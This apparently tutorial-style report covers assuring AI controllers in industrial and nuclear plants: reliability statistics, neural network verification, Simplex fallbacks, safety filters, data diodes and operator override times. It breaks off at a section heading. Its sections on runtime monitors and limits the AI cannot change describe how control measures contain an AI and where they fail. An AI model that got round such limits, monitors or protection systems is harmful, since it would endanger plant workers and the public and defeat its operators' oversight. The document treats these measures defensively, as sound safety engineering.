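The 3,000-demand rule leaves out what an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results, so they can sometimes justify the same claim with fewer demands. But an optimistic starting belief can produce an optimistic conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this danger by having the assessor commit to only a few statements about the system and then take the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses this approach to calculate a worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

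Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a trip fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and she wants to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The worst starting belief consistent with her 90% confidence puts 90% of the probability exactly at 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001. Each failure-free demand makes the higher failure rate slightly less likely. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 830 failure-free demands. If she had started only 50% confident, she would have needed about 3,270, more than the ordinary rule requires.

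The saving therefore depends on the evidence for the 90%. If an assessor simply assumes that figure, the result rests mostly on the assumption. For conventional software, an assessor might cite the record of similar systems from the same developer. There is much less evidence of this kind for neural networks, and the nuclear regulators hold that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability.

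Operating records can also mislead when they lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records four failures but not their types, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The same could happen with a grid protection log that doesn't separate needless trips from missed faults.

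Conservative methods seem more useful for deciding how far to extend a trial. In an approach Salako and Muhammad describe, an operator begins with limited use, calculates a worst-case chance of failure over a short period ahead, and expands use as failure-free experience builds up. The operator never has to make a claim about the next thousand years, but the early users bear some of the risk of the test.

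### Proving properties of small networks

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range, rather than testing a sample. The range may contain infinitely many inputs, so the program calculates bounds on each neuron's output and carries them through the network.

A simple network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons. The first outputs x − 0.5 when that is positive and zero otherwise. The second does the same with 0.5 − x. The network's output is their sum. Each neuron can reach 0.5, so adding their separate maximums gives an upper bound of 1. But the neurons are never positive at the same time, so the output never exceeds 0.5. The verifier can prove this by splitting the range at x = 0.5 and checking each half, where one of the neurons is always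 zero. A large network may need millions of such splits. The verifier stops when it has a proof, finds an input that breaks the property, or runs out of time.

The field holds an annual competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. These four sets of problems are the closest to industrial control:

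| What the network does | Property to check | Best result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions (45 networks of 300 neurons each) | Advice obeys set rules over a range of flight conditions | Three tools settled all 186 checks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples | Only five inputs |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts (three convolutional networks) | Prediction stays within bounds or moves in the right direction when readings change | Seven tools settled all 62 checks | Many checks cover only the surroundings of one recorded case |
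| Predicts power flows on a grid | Violations of grid limits stay below a threshold | One tool settled 68 of 69 checks | Loads close to a known workable case |
| Controls a simple model of a drone | The drone settles down and stays stable | Two tools settled all 80 checks | The model of the drone is itself a small neural network |

The drone problems come closest to closed-loop use, where the effects of a harmless-looking output can build up and cause damage. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN (2026)*, a tutorial on the competition's winning tool, explains how to set up proofs of stability and safety for closed-loop controllers. These proofs apply to a mathematical model of the equipment, so a controller proven safe could still crash a real drone with a worn motor.

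Other work shows how much ordinary tests can miss. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find low-cost operating settings for simulated grids with 57 to 793 connection points. On the largest grid, one network was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver. It never exceeded a voltage limit by more than 1% of normal voltage in 5,000 test cases, but a verification program could guarantee only that the excess would stay below 53 times normal voltage.

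A bound that loose is useless, but such a voltage might never occur, because the true worst case lies somewhere between the test result and the bound. Giraud and colleagues trained a second version that was penalized for poor worst-case bounds. It did slightly worse in the tests, with an excess of up to 5%, but the bound fell to 35% of normal voltage. They acknowledge that this may still be too much for a real grid. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the second version would never overload a line at any combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The guarantee assumes that the grid keeps its modelled layout, and it does not cover how fast generators can change their output.

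A proof can replace a very long test, but only for the property and range of readings that the engineer specified. If readings leave that range, or a sensor reports a false value inside it, the proof no longer shows that the plant is safe. Retraining also voids the proof, but redoing the proof is far quicker than repeating years of operation. The competition allowed each tool at most six hours for all 186 aircraft checks.

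Verifiers make mistakes too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave most of these answers, but the winner also gave one. The runner-up, which its developers call "vibe-coded" because AI wrote much of the code, gave none. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check, so that an owner would not have to trust the tool.

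### Simulation and rare events

A simulator can run 30,000 reactor trips without endangering anyone. Engineers can also use a technique called importance sampling, which makes rare events common in the simulation. Suppose a heatwave coincides with the loss of a major power line on one day in 10,000. Engineers can make this happen on one simulated day in ten, 1,000 times as often as in reality, and count each resulting failure as one-thousandth of a failure. They can then estimate the true failure rate from far fewer runs.

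The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of one day in 10,000. If the combination is actually ten times as common, the estimated contribution of these failures will be a tenth of what it should be, and more runs won't correct it. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require validated models or detailed data. Egawa and Mariani add that some effects, such as hardware delays in a feedback loop, are hard to simulate, and recommend physical tests to check the simulator and find unexpected behavior. Simulation is therefore most useful where engineers understand the equipment well but can't safely test it, as with a reactor trip, and it provides little information about accidents that nobody thought to include.

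### How an assurance case uses the evidence

None of these methods can establish a failure rate alone, so owners combine them in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known method for learning systems is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. In its six stages, engineers set out what the wider system needs from the model, turn this into measurable requirements, justify the choice of data, explain how they trained the model, verify it against the requirements, and show that it still meets them once installed. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. AMLAS does not supply a failure rate, and a well-organised case can still rest on weak data. Another approach, Assurance 2.0, puts more emphasis on "defeaters", specific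 reasons why a claim might be false.

Suppose an owner wants a frozen neural network to control the steam to a distillation column. The owner's main claim is that the network's errors will push the column above its design pressure less than once in 1,000 years. The owner divides this into two smaller claims, that the network will drive the pressure to the trip point less than once a year and that the trip will fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

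For the first claim, the owner has three years of operation in which the network never caused a trip. By the 3/p rule, this rules out a rate above one a year with 95% confidence, provided future operation resembles those years. A formal proof shows that the network never requests more than 80% of full steam for any readings within the instruments' range, and simulations cover start-ups and cooling failures. The second claim rests on a conventional SIL 3 assessment of the trip. Multiplying one event a year by one failure in 1,000 gives the required figure. Without the trip, the owner would need 3,000 years of operation to support that figure.

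The weakest step is the multiplication, because it is valid only if the network and the trip fail independently. Suppose both use the same pressure sensor, and once in 100 years it sticks at a low reading without anyone noticing. The network then adds steam when the pressure is already high enough, and the trip doesn't activate because it receives the same low reading. That fault makes the column ten times less safe than the owner claimed. A separate sensor for the trip would fix this, but the owner would still have to look for other shared causes, such as a technician who miscalibrates both sensors on the same day.

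## Independent limits, protection and recovery

In the distillation example, three years of experience with a neural network could support a claim about a thousand years only because a conventional trip backed up the network. Engineers can apply the same reasoning to the rest of the plant, by assuming that the AI will sometimes produce a bad output and designing everything around it so that the output does little harm. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that in many applications, combining AI with the simplest possible technology may be an effective way to keep the AI's unknown failures from causing harm.

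### Limits the AI cannot change

Protection can begin before the AI receives any data, with software that rejects readings that are missing, out of date or physically impossible. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks in a system that learns to adjust the chilled-water valves of hotel air conditioning. When a sensor drops out, the software fills the gap with the value that unit usually shows at that time of day. This is sensible for forecasting, but a safety monitor can't rely on it, because a filled-in temperature would look normal even during a fire.

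Output limits restrict the values an AI can send, and rate limits restrict how quickly those values can change. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025) used both in a simulation of a 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten salt. The AI chose target power levels, which the plant's design limited to between 50% and 100% of full power. A separate algorithm, called a reference governor, checked each target against limits on pump flow and temperature before passing a setpoint to the plant. The control rods could move no faster than about 0.3 mm per second, equivalent to 5% of full power per minute. If the AI raised the target from 50% to 100% at once, the change in power would therefore take about ten minutes, which leaves time for other equipment or a person to respond.

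The AI must not be able to change its own limits. The hotel AI can retrain every night without gradually loosening them, because they contain nothing that training can adjust. An AI that sends setpoints to a valve doesn't need permission to edit alarm settings, trip thresholds or its own limits. It must not be able to interfere with the protection system either. That system can't be a second copy of the AI's software, because both copies would share the same faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in mission-critical operations, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where such shared faults are the main concern about common-cause failure.

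Fixed limits also don't adjust to the state of the plant. Heating a vessel at 80% of full power may be harmless when it is at 60 °C and dangerous when it is at 98 °C. A limit low enough to be safe at 98 °C would make the AI useless at 60 °C, so engineers often add a monitor that takes the plant's current state into account.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an AI with a simpler controller that engineers trust. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to try out new, complex controllers safely on equipment where a failure could be dangerous. With an AI as the complex controller, it works like this:

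1. The AI reads the state of the plant and proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where that action could take the plant before the next check, allowing for errors in the sensors and the prediction.
3. A switching rule tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the plant within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.
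5. When the plant is stable and well inside its limits again, the monitor can return control to the AI.

The test in step 3 checks whether the fallback can still succeed, which is stricter than checking whether the plant is within its limits now. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers call the states from which the fallback can still succeed its recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe this region. If they overestimate its size, the switch comes too late, and if they underestimate it, the fallback takes over from the AI unnecessarily.

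Simplex greatly reduces what engineers have to prove, because they need strong evidence for the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, but not for the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the AI's authority rather than making the AI fully verifiable.

A bad fallback can be worse than none. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk while a recovery controller took over whenever it seemed about to fall. With an inadequate recovery controller, the robot fell about three times as often as it did without one. Each result averages ten training runs. An old plant controller that nobody has tuned since the AI was installed could cause the same problem.

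Engineers can usually analyse a simple fallback in advance, but some plants need a complicated one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this analysis with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The checks prevented every collision, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. A related method, the predictive safety filter, calculates a backup path at every step and accepts the AI's action only if a safe path remains afterwards. Both methods need a sufficiently accurate prediction model and a computer that finishes the calculation in time.

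### Working out when to switch

Suppose a vessel must stay below 100 °C and can heat up by at most 0.5 °C per second. After the temperature crosses the monitor's threshold, detection and switching take 3 seconds, and the AI may keep heating at full power until they are complete. The fallback then brings the rate of rise down to zero in a straight line over 10 seconds, so the average rate during that time is 0.25 °C per second. The total rise is:

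0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 °C

The switch must therefore begin by 96 °C. Starting at exactly 96 °C leaves no margin, and the figure is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

| What is different from the assumptions | Peak temperature with a 96 °C threshold | Threshold that would have been needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 °C | 96 °C |
| The vessel is five-eighths full and heats at 0.8 °C per second | 102.4 °C | 93.6 °C |
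| The heater is stronger than assumed and also gives 0.8 °C per second, but the fallback slows the rise no faster than before and needs 16 seconds | 104.8 °C | 91.2 °C |
| The sensor reads 2 °C low | 102 °C | 94 °C |
| The heater is stronger and the sensor reads 2 °C low | 106.8 °C | 89.2 °C |

A sensor can read low without being faulty. If its reading lags the liquid's temperature by 4 seconds, it will be 2 °C too low whenever the temperature is rising at its maximum rate. A second sensor of a different type helps, because the monitor can switch when either one crosses the threshold or when the two disagree by more than 1 °C. However, a fault in either sensor can then take the AI out of service unnecessarily.

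A threshold of 89.2 °C, which allows for every error, would prevent the AI from ever running the vessel at 92 °C, even if that were the most efficient temperature. A better rule also uses the current rate of rise. Suppose the temperature is climbing at only 0.1 °C per second, and a rate limit stops the AI from increasing that rate by more than 0.02 °C per second each second. With the same delay and fallback, the vessel would then warm by only about 0.65 °C after the switch began, so the AI could keep control up to about 99.3 °C if the measurements were exact. Without the rate limit, the threshold would have to be low enough to allow for the AI going to full heat at any moment.

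### Correcting single actions

Simplex removes the AI from control entirely, whereas an action filter leaves the AI in control but changes any action that would bring the plant too close to a limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures the safety margin when the plant is in state x. It is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the vessel, h(x) is 100 minus the temperature.

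If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, the filter allows only actions that satisfy:

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under action u. On the right, α is a function that grows with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The condition therefore lets the plant use up its safety margin quickly while there is plenty left, more slowly as it runs out, and not at all once it is gone. If the plant starts inside the limits and the condition always holds, it stays inside. The filter picks the permitted action closest to what the AI proposed.

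Computers act in steps, so Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, use a step-by-step version:

h(next) ≥ (1 − s) × h(now)

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the plant may use up in one step. With one-second steps and s = 0.1, a vessel at 90 °C has a margin of 10 °C and may warm by up to 1 °C in the next second. The heater can't warm it that fast, so the filter does nothing. The filter begins to act at 95 °C, where the permitted rise is 0.5 °C, the most the heater can produce in one second. At 98 °C it permits only 0.2 °C.

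If s were raised to 0.2, the filter wouldn't intervene until 97.5 °C, but the rise would then have to slow down twice as fast, by 0.1 °C per second each second. The equipment in the switching example can slow it at only half that rate, so the filter would calculate a safe action that the vessel couldn't carry out. A function is a control barrier function only if every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Even s = 0.1 works here only if the equipment responds immediately, because a 3-second delay would break the rule.

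Filters can also chatter, which means that the action jumps rapidly back and forth near the limit. On a real valve this causes wear.

Another way to contain an AI is to let it provide only a first guess. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) trained a model to adjust a simulated nuclear plant's output to changing demand over 48 hours. When the model controlled the plant itself, it sometimes broke safety limits, mostly by small amounts. When it instead gave a conventional optimiser a starting point, the optimiser worked faster and its plans stayed within the limits.

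### How filters and monitors perform in tests

Physical tests are still scarce. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch ran their filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the filter never took longer than about 28. They also offer a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but their formal guarantees apply only to the exact version. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) reports a test of a predictive safety filter on a real loader under construction-site conditions, while an AI controlled the loader's speed. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real deployments in data-centre cooling has not kept up with the algorithms.

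*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a filter for inverters, the devices that connect batteries, solar farms and wind farms to the grid. The filter makes each inverter supply extra power when the frequency is about to leave a chosen band, here 0.07 hertz either side of 60. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed it with a simple grid model, then tested it on a much more detailed simulation of a standard grid with 39 buses, or connection points. When demand suddenly rose by 525 megawatts, the frequency at several inverters fell below the band without the filters. With the filters, it stayed within the band, whether the grid had five inverters and five generators or seven inverters and three generators.

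The filters failed in two ways that could be expected from the vessel example. When two inverters reached their maximum power, the frequency at one of them dropped below the band. Frequencies also left the band when the filters' time constant (a measure of lag) exceeded about 0.012 seconds, and the detailed simulation showed violations sooner than the simple one. These tests used one disturbance and a conventional controller, so they show that the filter can work on a realistic grid model but not how well it would contain an AI.

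Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested AI in 20 simulated episodes in which a power line failed. A filter simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with "do nothing" if the action would overload a line.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line loading (1 = limit) | Vetoes per episode |
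|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| AI with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level AI with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled survival but didn't keep the lines within their limits, probably because the failed line had already caused an overload that doing nothing could not relieve. Malik counts all vetoes together, so it's unclear how many were unnecessary. On a larger grid, a version that relied on the filter alone had 18.8 vetoes per episode and slightly higher line loading than an unfiltered AI. The paper describes that version once as a trained AI and once as random actions, so the comparison is weak evidence about a filter's drawbacks.

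A filter needs a model of the equipment and adds a margin for the model's errors. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) built models from data collected while an existing controller flew simulated drones, and set margins meant to cover the error 95% of the time. When newly trained AIs flew the drones, the margins covered the error as little as 3% of the time. The old controller had varied its actions so little that the model could not learn what each motor did. For one drone, the model had the effect of one of the four motors backwards, yet it still predicted the old controller's flights well.

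Many industrial plants have the same problem, because their records come mostly from steady operation under conventional control. Varying the motor commands during data collection raised coverage to between 88% and 96%, but operators of a chemical plant may be reluctant to vary its controls in a similar way. Kushwaha and Biron therefore also tested complete systems, including the filter, in new simulated flights and other tasks. With a filter added after training, 114 of 120 AIs passed a statistical safety test, compared with 78 without one. In simulated walking and running, however, the filter still allowed speeding in up to 2.4% of steps, and a margin large enough to pass the test removed most of the performance. The paper replaces an earlier version, some of whose claims failed the authors' own audit.

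Perfect safety results can also hide how rarely the AI was in control. In one simulation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the system never became unsafe, but the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. An owner who reads only the number of violations would not notice this, so a test report needs to include how often the AI was in control.

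### When switching off is not enough

The vessel is easy to make safe. If the protection system cuts the heat, the vessel cools down and can stay cold for as long as necessary. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so cooling has to continue. A power grid has no comparable safe state because customers need electricity continuously. Disconnecting the AI leaves the grid with whatever power flows and open breakers it had at that moment.

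Services like this need a fallback that can do the whole job, perhaps less efficiently. The fallback also needs enough spare capacity, which the inverters that ran out of power lacked. Regular use is one way to keep it ready. In the chiller trials, for example, Luo and colleagues used their fallback every other day.

CISA and its partners advise owners to make sure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations, and that their safety and incident plans include instructions for bypassing or replacing it. People may have to carry out those instructions, which takes longer than an automatic switch.

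The connection to the AI can also fail while both ends are working. A local controller that keeps repeating the last command could then be dangerous. If the vessel were at 80 °C and the last command were full heat, it would reach 100 °C in 40 seconds. Keeping the last setpoint is usually safer, because the controller continues to measure the temperature and hold it at that temperature. In either case, the controller needs a timer that starts the fallback when no valid message has arrived for a set period. That period might be a few seconds for the vessel, but a chiller plant that receives new settings every five minutes can wait longer.

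Running the AI in the cloud makes such interruptions more likely and adds delay. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site or without a continuous internet connection. The inverter filters avoid the problem because each uses only its own frequency measurements and sends nothing to the others.

### Handing control over and back

Switching from an AI to a fallback controller can itself upset a plant. Suppose the AI has a valve 70% open and the fallback calculates that it should be 30% open. If the valve moves there at once, pressure and flow may change abruptly. Many conventional controllers also add up past errors, so one that has been idle for hours may start with a large, outdated correction. Engineers prevent both problems by making the fallback track the current command, so that it starts from the valve's actual position.

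The hotel system does this with its rate limit. Each command can differ by at most ten percentage points from the last one executed, whichever controller issued it. The valve would go from 70% to 30% in four steps, five minutes apart. That is fast enough for a hotel room but far too slow for the heated vessel, so a protection system must be able to override the rate limit.

The rule for giving control back to the AI has to prevent rapid switching. If the monitor removed the AI at 96 °C and restored it at 95.9 °C, the two controllers could swap places every few seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return only when the system is both safe and stable. Ali and colleagues use separate thresholds for giving and removing control. Their AI can take control of a unit after at least five hours of observation if its predicted violation rate is below 40%,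 or if an operator approves it. It loses control automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. The gap between these thresholds prevents constant switching, but rates this high are tolerable only because the worst result is an uncomfortable room. So far the AI has run only in shadow mode, where the software logs its commands for 104 units but doesn't carry them out, so nobody has tested these handovers in a working hotel.

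The original problem may also remain after the vessel has cooled and stabilized. If the AI misjudges how fast the vessel heats, it will repeat the mistake as soon as it regains control. An owner could let the AI resume control automatically once and, if the problem recurs, keep it off until an engineer has found the cause.

### Letting data out but not in

An attacker who takes over an AI may be able to reach the equipment through the AI's connections. CISA and its partners therefore recommend that the control network push data out to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to the network. Where data has to go to business networks, they advise one-way transfers and an intermediate storage area that the owner audits.

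The strictest form of this is a data diode, a device whose hardware can send data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at the control network's end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other end. No software fault or stolen password can make the detector transmit. A model on the receiving side can forecast demand or look for signs of wear in a turbine, but it cannot move a valve.

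Closed-loop use needs a return path for commands, so a diode alone can't isolate it. The owner can instead run the AI inside the control network or strictly limit what the return path can carry. In the hotel system, a single program communicates with the building's controls. It sends commands only to units that someone has marked as live, and only after the limits have been applied. For a heated vessel, the return path could carry only the target temperature, which the local controller would check before using.

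When an AI only gives advice, the return path can be a person, as in the six-month trial at Yokkaichi. That arrangement would have been compatible with a diode, but only the operator could have stopped a bad recommendation.

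## What an operator needs in order to override an AI system

To override an AI, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and check whether the plant responds. A stop button helps only with acting, and the override fails if any step fails or if the steps together take too long.

Nuclear regulators have examined this chain for decades, because a reactor's safety analysis may rely on people or machines to carry out certain actions, known as credited actions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) describes how the agency's staff review the credited actions that people perform. Staff still use it, and *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) refers reviewers to it for the detailed procedures.

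### Time available and time required

Reviewers compare the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the start of the problem to the point where nobody can prevent the harm, and engineers calculate it from how the plant would behave. The time required is how long the operators need to complete every step of their response.

The NRC expects a plant's owner to divide the work into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm or checking that a valve is open, and to estimate the time for each. The estimate has to include time to think and, if the crew needs extra people, time to call them in. The owner can assume the use of only those alarms, displays and controls that would work during the accident. The owner then adds a margin and explains why it is large enough.

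Suppose an AI that controls cooling water slowly starves a pump, which will fail after 30 minutes. An operator notices within 2 minutes. Diagnosing the fault and choosing a response takes 12 minutes, and switching off the AI and opening a valve by hand takes 5. The flow needs another 6 minutes to recover enough for the operator to confirm that the action worked. The time required is:

2 + 12 + 5 + 6 = 25 minutes

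The remaining five minutes are enough only if they cover whatever a drill leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a colleague who is at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds. NRC guidance from 2007 on what operators do outside the control room during a fire distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, which a drill with one crew can show. It is reliable only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions.

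Diagnosis may be the least certain step when the system uses AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional controls and check one instrument against another, so they can usually recognise a fault easily. They can't memorise a neural network's logic in the same way. If diagnosis takes 18 minutes instead of 12, the override takes 31 minutes and comes too late.

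As a rough calculation, suppose the total time averages 25 minutes and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The override would then take longer than 30 minutes about 11% of the time. An automatic safety function that failed that often would not reach even SIL 1. The operators would need about 34 minutes available to reduce the chance of a late override to 1%. Real response times often include a few very slow ones, which would make the risk higher.

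The NRC expects the analysis to be easy if the action is simple and the crew has several hours. It warns that a yes-or-no analysis may not be able to justify relying on a complicated action when the crew has tens of minutes at most.

Plant owners have sometimes relied on operators where the rules required physical protection. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables for safety equipment that was supposed to be independent, the NRC required plants to separate such cables by distance or fire barriers. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material was found to give less protection than the rules required. Some plants compensated by planning for operators to go to the equipment and work it by hand, without asking the NRC to review the plans. In 2002, the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules. It would approve some of these actions, but only with evidence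 that they were reliable, because they replaced barriers that seldom fail. The owner of an AI system could make the same mistake by writing "the operator will intervene" in a safety case instead of providing a protection system.

### Approval, veto and supervision

Between approving each of an AI's actions and only supervising it, there is a third arrangement, the veto. The AI announces an action and goes ahead after a set delay unless the operator refuses. With the times from the pump example, the three compare like this:

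| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What the operator has to finish in time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The action doesn't happen | Diagnosis and decision: 12 minutes for each proposal | The operator approves out of habit, or a necessary action comes too late |
| Veto | The action goes ahead after the delay | Noticing, diagnosis and decision: 14 minutes, within the delay | The operator is busy elsewhere and the delay runs out |
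| Supervision | The action has already happened | The whole chain: 25 minutes, before the damage | Nobody notices, or reversing the action takes too long |

Approval is the strictest of the three but takes the most work. If the AI makes a proposal every 15 minutes and each check takes 12, the operator has three minutes between checks for everything else. A veto with a 14-minute delay gives the operator about as much time to think, but the action goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond, whereas under approval it doesn't. Approval is therefore better where an unwanted action would do more harm than a missed one, and a veto is better in the opposite case.

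The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) divides automation in a similar way. Its "operation by consent" corresponds to approval. In "operation by exception", the system runs by itself except in specified situations, where operators have to approve critical decisions. At the highest level, autonomous operation, operators may monitor the system but normally can't disable it. Supervision of that kind would not include an override, so a buyer needs to ask what a supplier means by "supervision".

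An operator's approval is a useful check only if there is time to evaluate the proposal. Suppose an AI proposes to disconnect a power line and gives the operator ten seconds to agree. If a proper check takes minutes, the operator can only go by how much they trust the AI in general. If 99 of the last 100 proposals were good, saying yes every time is a sensible habit, but the operator will then approve the bad proposal too, and it will still be logged as approved by a person.

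When an operator doesn't answer an approval request in time, the designer has already made the important decision by choosing what the AI does next. If the AI waits, a correct action may come too late, but if it can proceed without an answer, the approval step is a formality. For events as fast as the 2025 Iberian cascade, people have to set the AI's limits and the conditions under which it may act beforehand.

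### Bainbridge's argument

Supervision may look like the easiest job of the three. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can in fact make the operator's remaining work harder. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations they did not foresee.
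2. The operator's job is then to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
3. People are bad at monitoring something that rarely changes. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.
4. Skills fade without use. Operators who seldom control a plant by hand become clumsier at it and slower to recall how the plant behaves.
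5. Operators who have only been watching also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
6. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

Automation leaves operators with the rare, hard cases but takes away the practice that would prepare them. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

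She also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, an AI might respond to a partly blocked pipe by running a pump harder. The temperature stays normal until the pump reaches its maximum, and the operator then takes over a plant that has a fault and no spare capacity.

Designers can address part of this problem by choosing operators' tasks deliberately instead of leaving them whatever wasn't automated. The NRC expects an applicant to look at all of the operators' duties together, including monitoring automation and taking over from it, and to check that they don't interfere with one another. Another option is adaptive automation, which changes the division of work between people and machines according to the operators' workload and the state of the plant. The software need not be able to learn. The NRC thinks this approach may help operators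 with changing workloads, but its guidance doesn't yet cover how to design the conditions that trigger a change.

Operators also need training. Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. An hour of manual control in a 12-hour shift would give up about a twelfth of the AI's savings. Morrow and Hughes Green, psychologists at the US regulator, also call for regular training and realistic simulation in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026). Operators in today's plants already have long quiet periods followed by sudden surges of mental work, and the two psychologists expect this pattern to become more pronounced in advanced reactors.

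Neither answer fully deals with the first premise, because instructors can rehearse only the failures they have thought of. General practice in running the plant probably helps with unforeseen failures, but it may not be enough. A designer can avoid the problem more completely by building a plant that needs no operator action to stay safe, as some developers of new reactors intend.

### What experiments have found

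An operator can trust an AI too much or too little. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Trained operators might do better, but the result suggests that displaying a correct reading doesn't ensure that anyone uses it.

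Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. More automation improved performance in routine conditions, but it reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, which in a control room is the step from a monitoring model to an advisory system.

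The pattern may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the same trade-off when they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator. These crews had long training and a full set of instruments, which most laboratory participants lack. The result is a good reason not to apply the students' error rates to a control room, but it doesn't show that experienced crews are immune.

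*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People seem to be better at judging when to overrule an AI if they can do the task well themselves. If that also holds in control rooms, the fading skills that worried Bainbridge would make operators worse at judging the AI as well as at taking over from it.

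### A grid operator who mistrusted the advice

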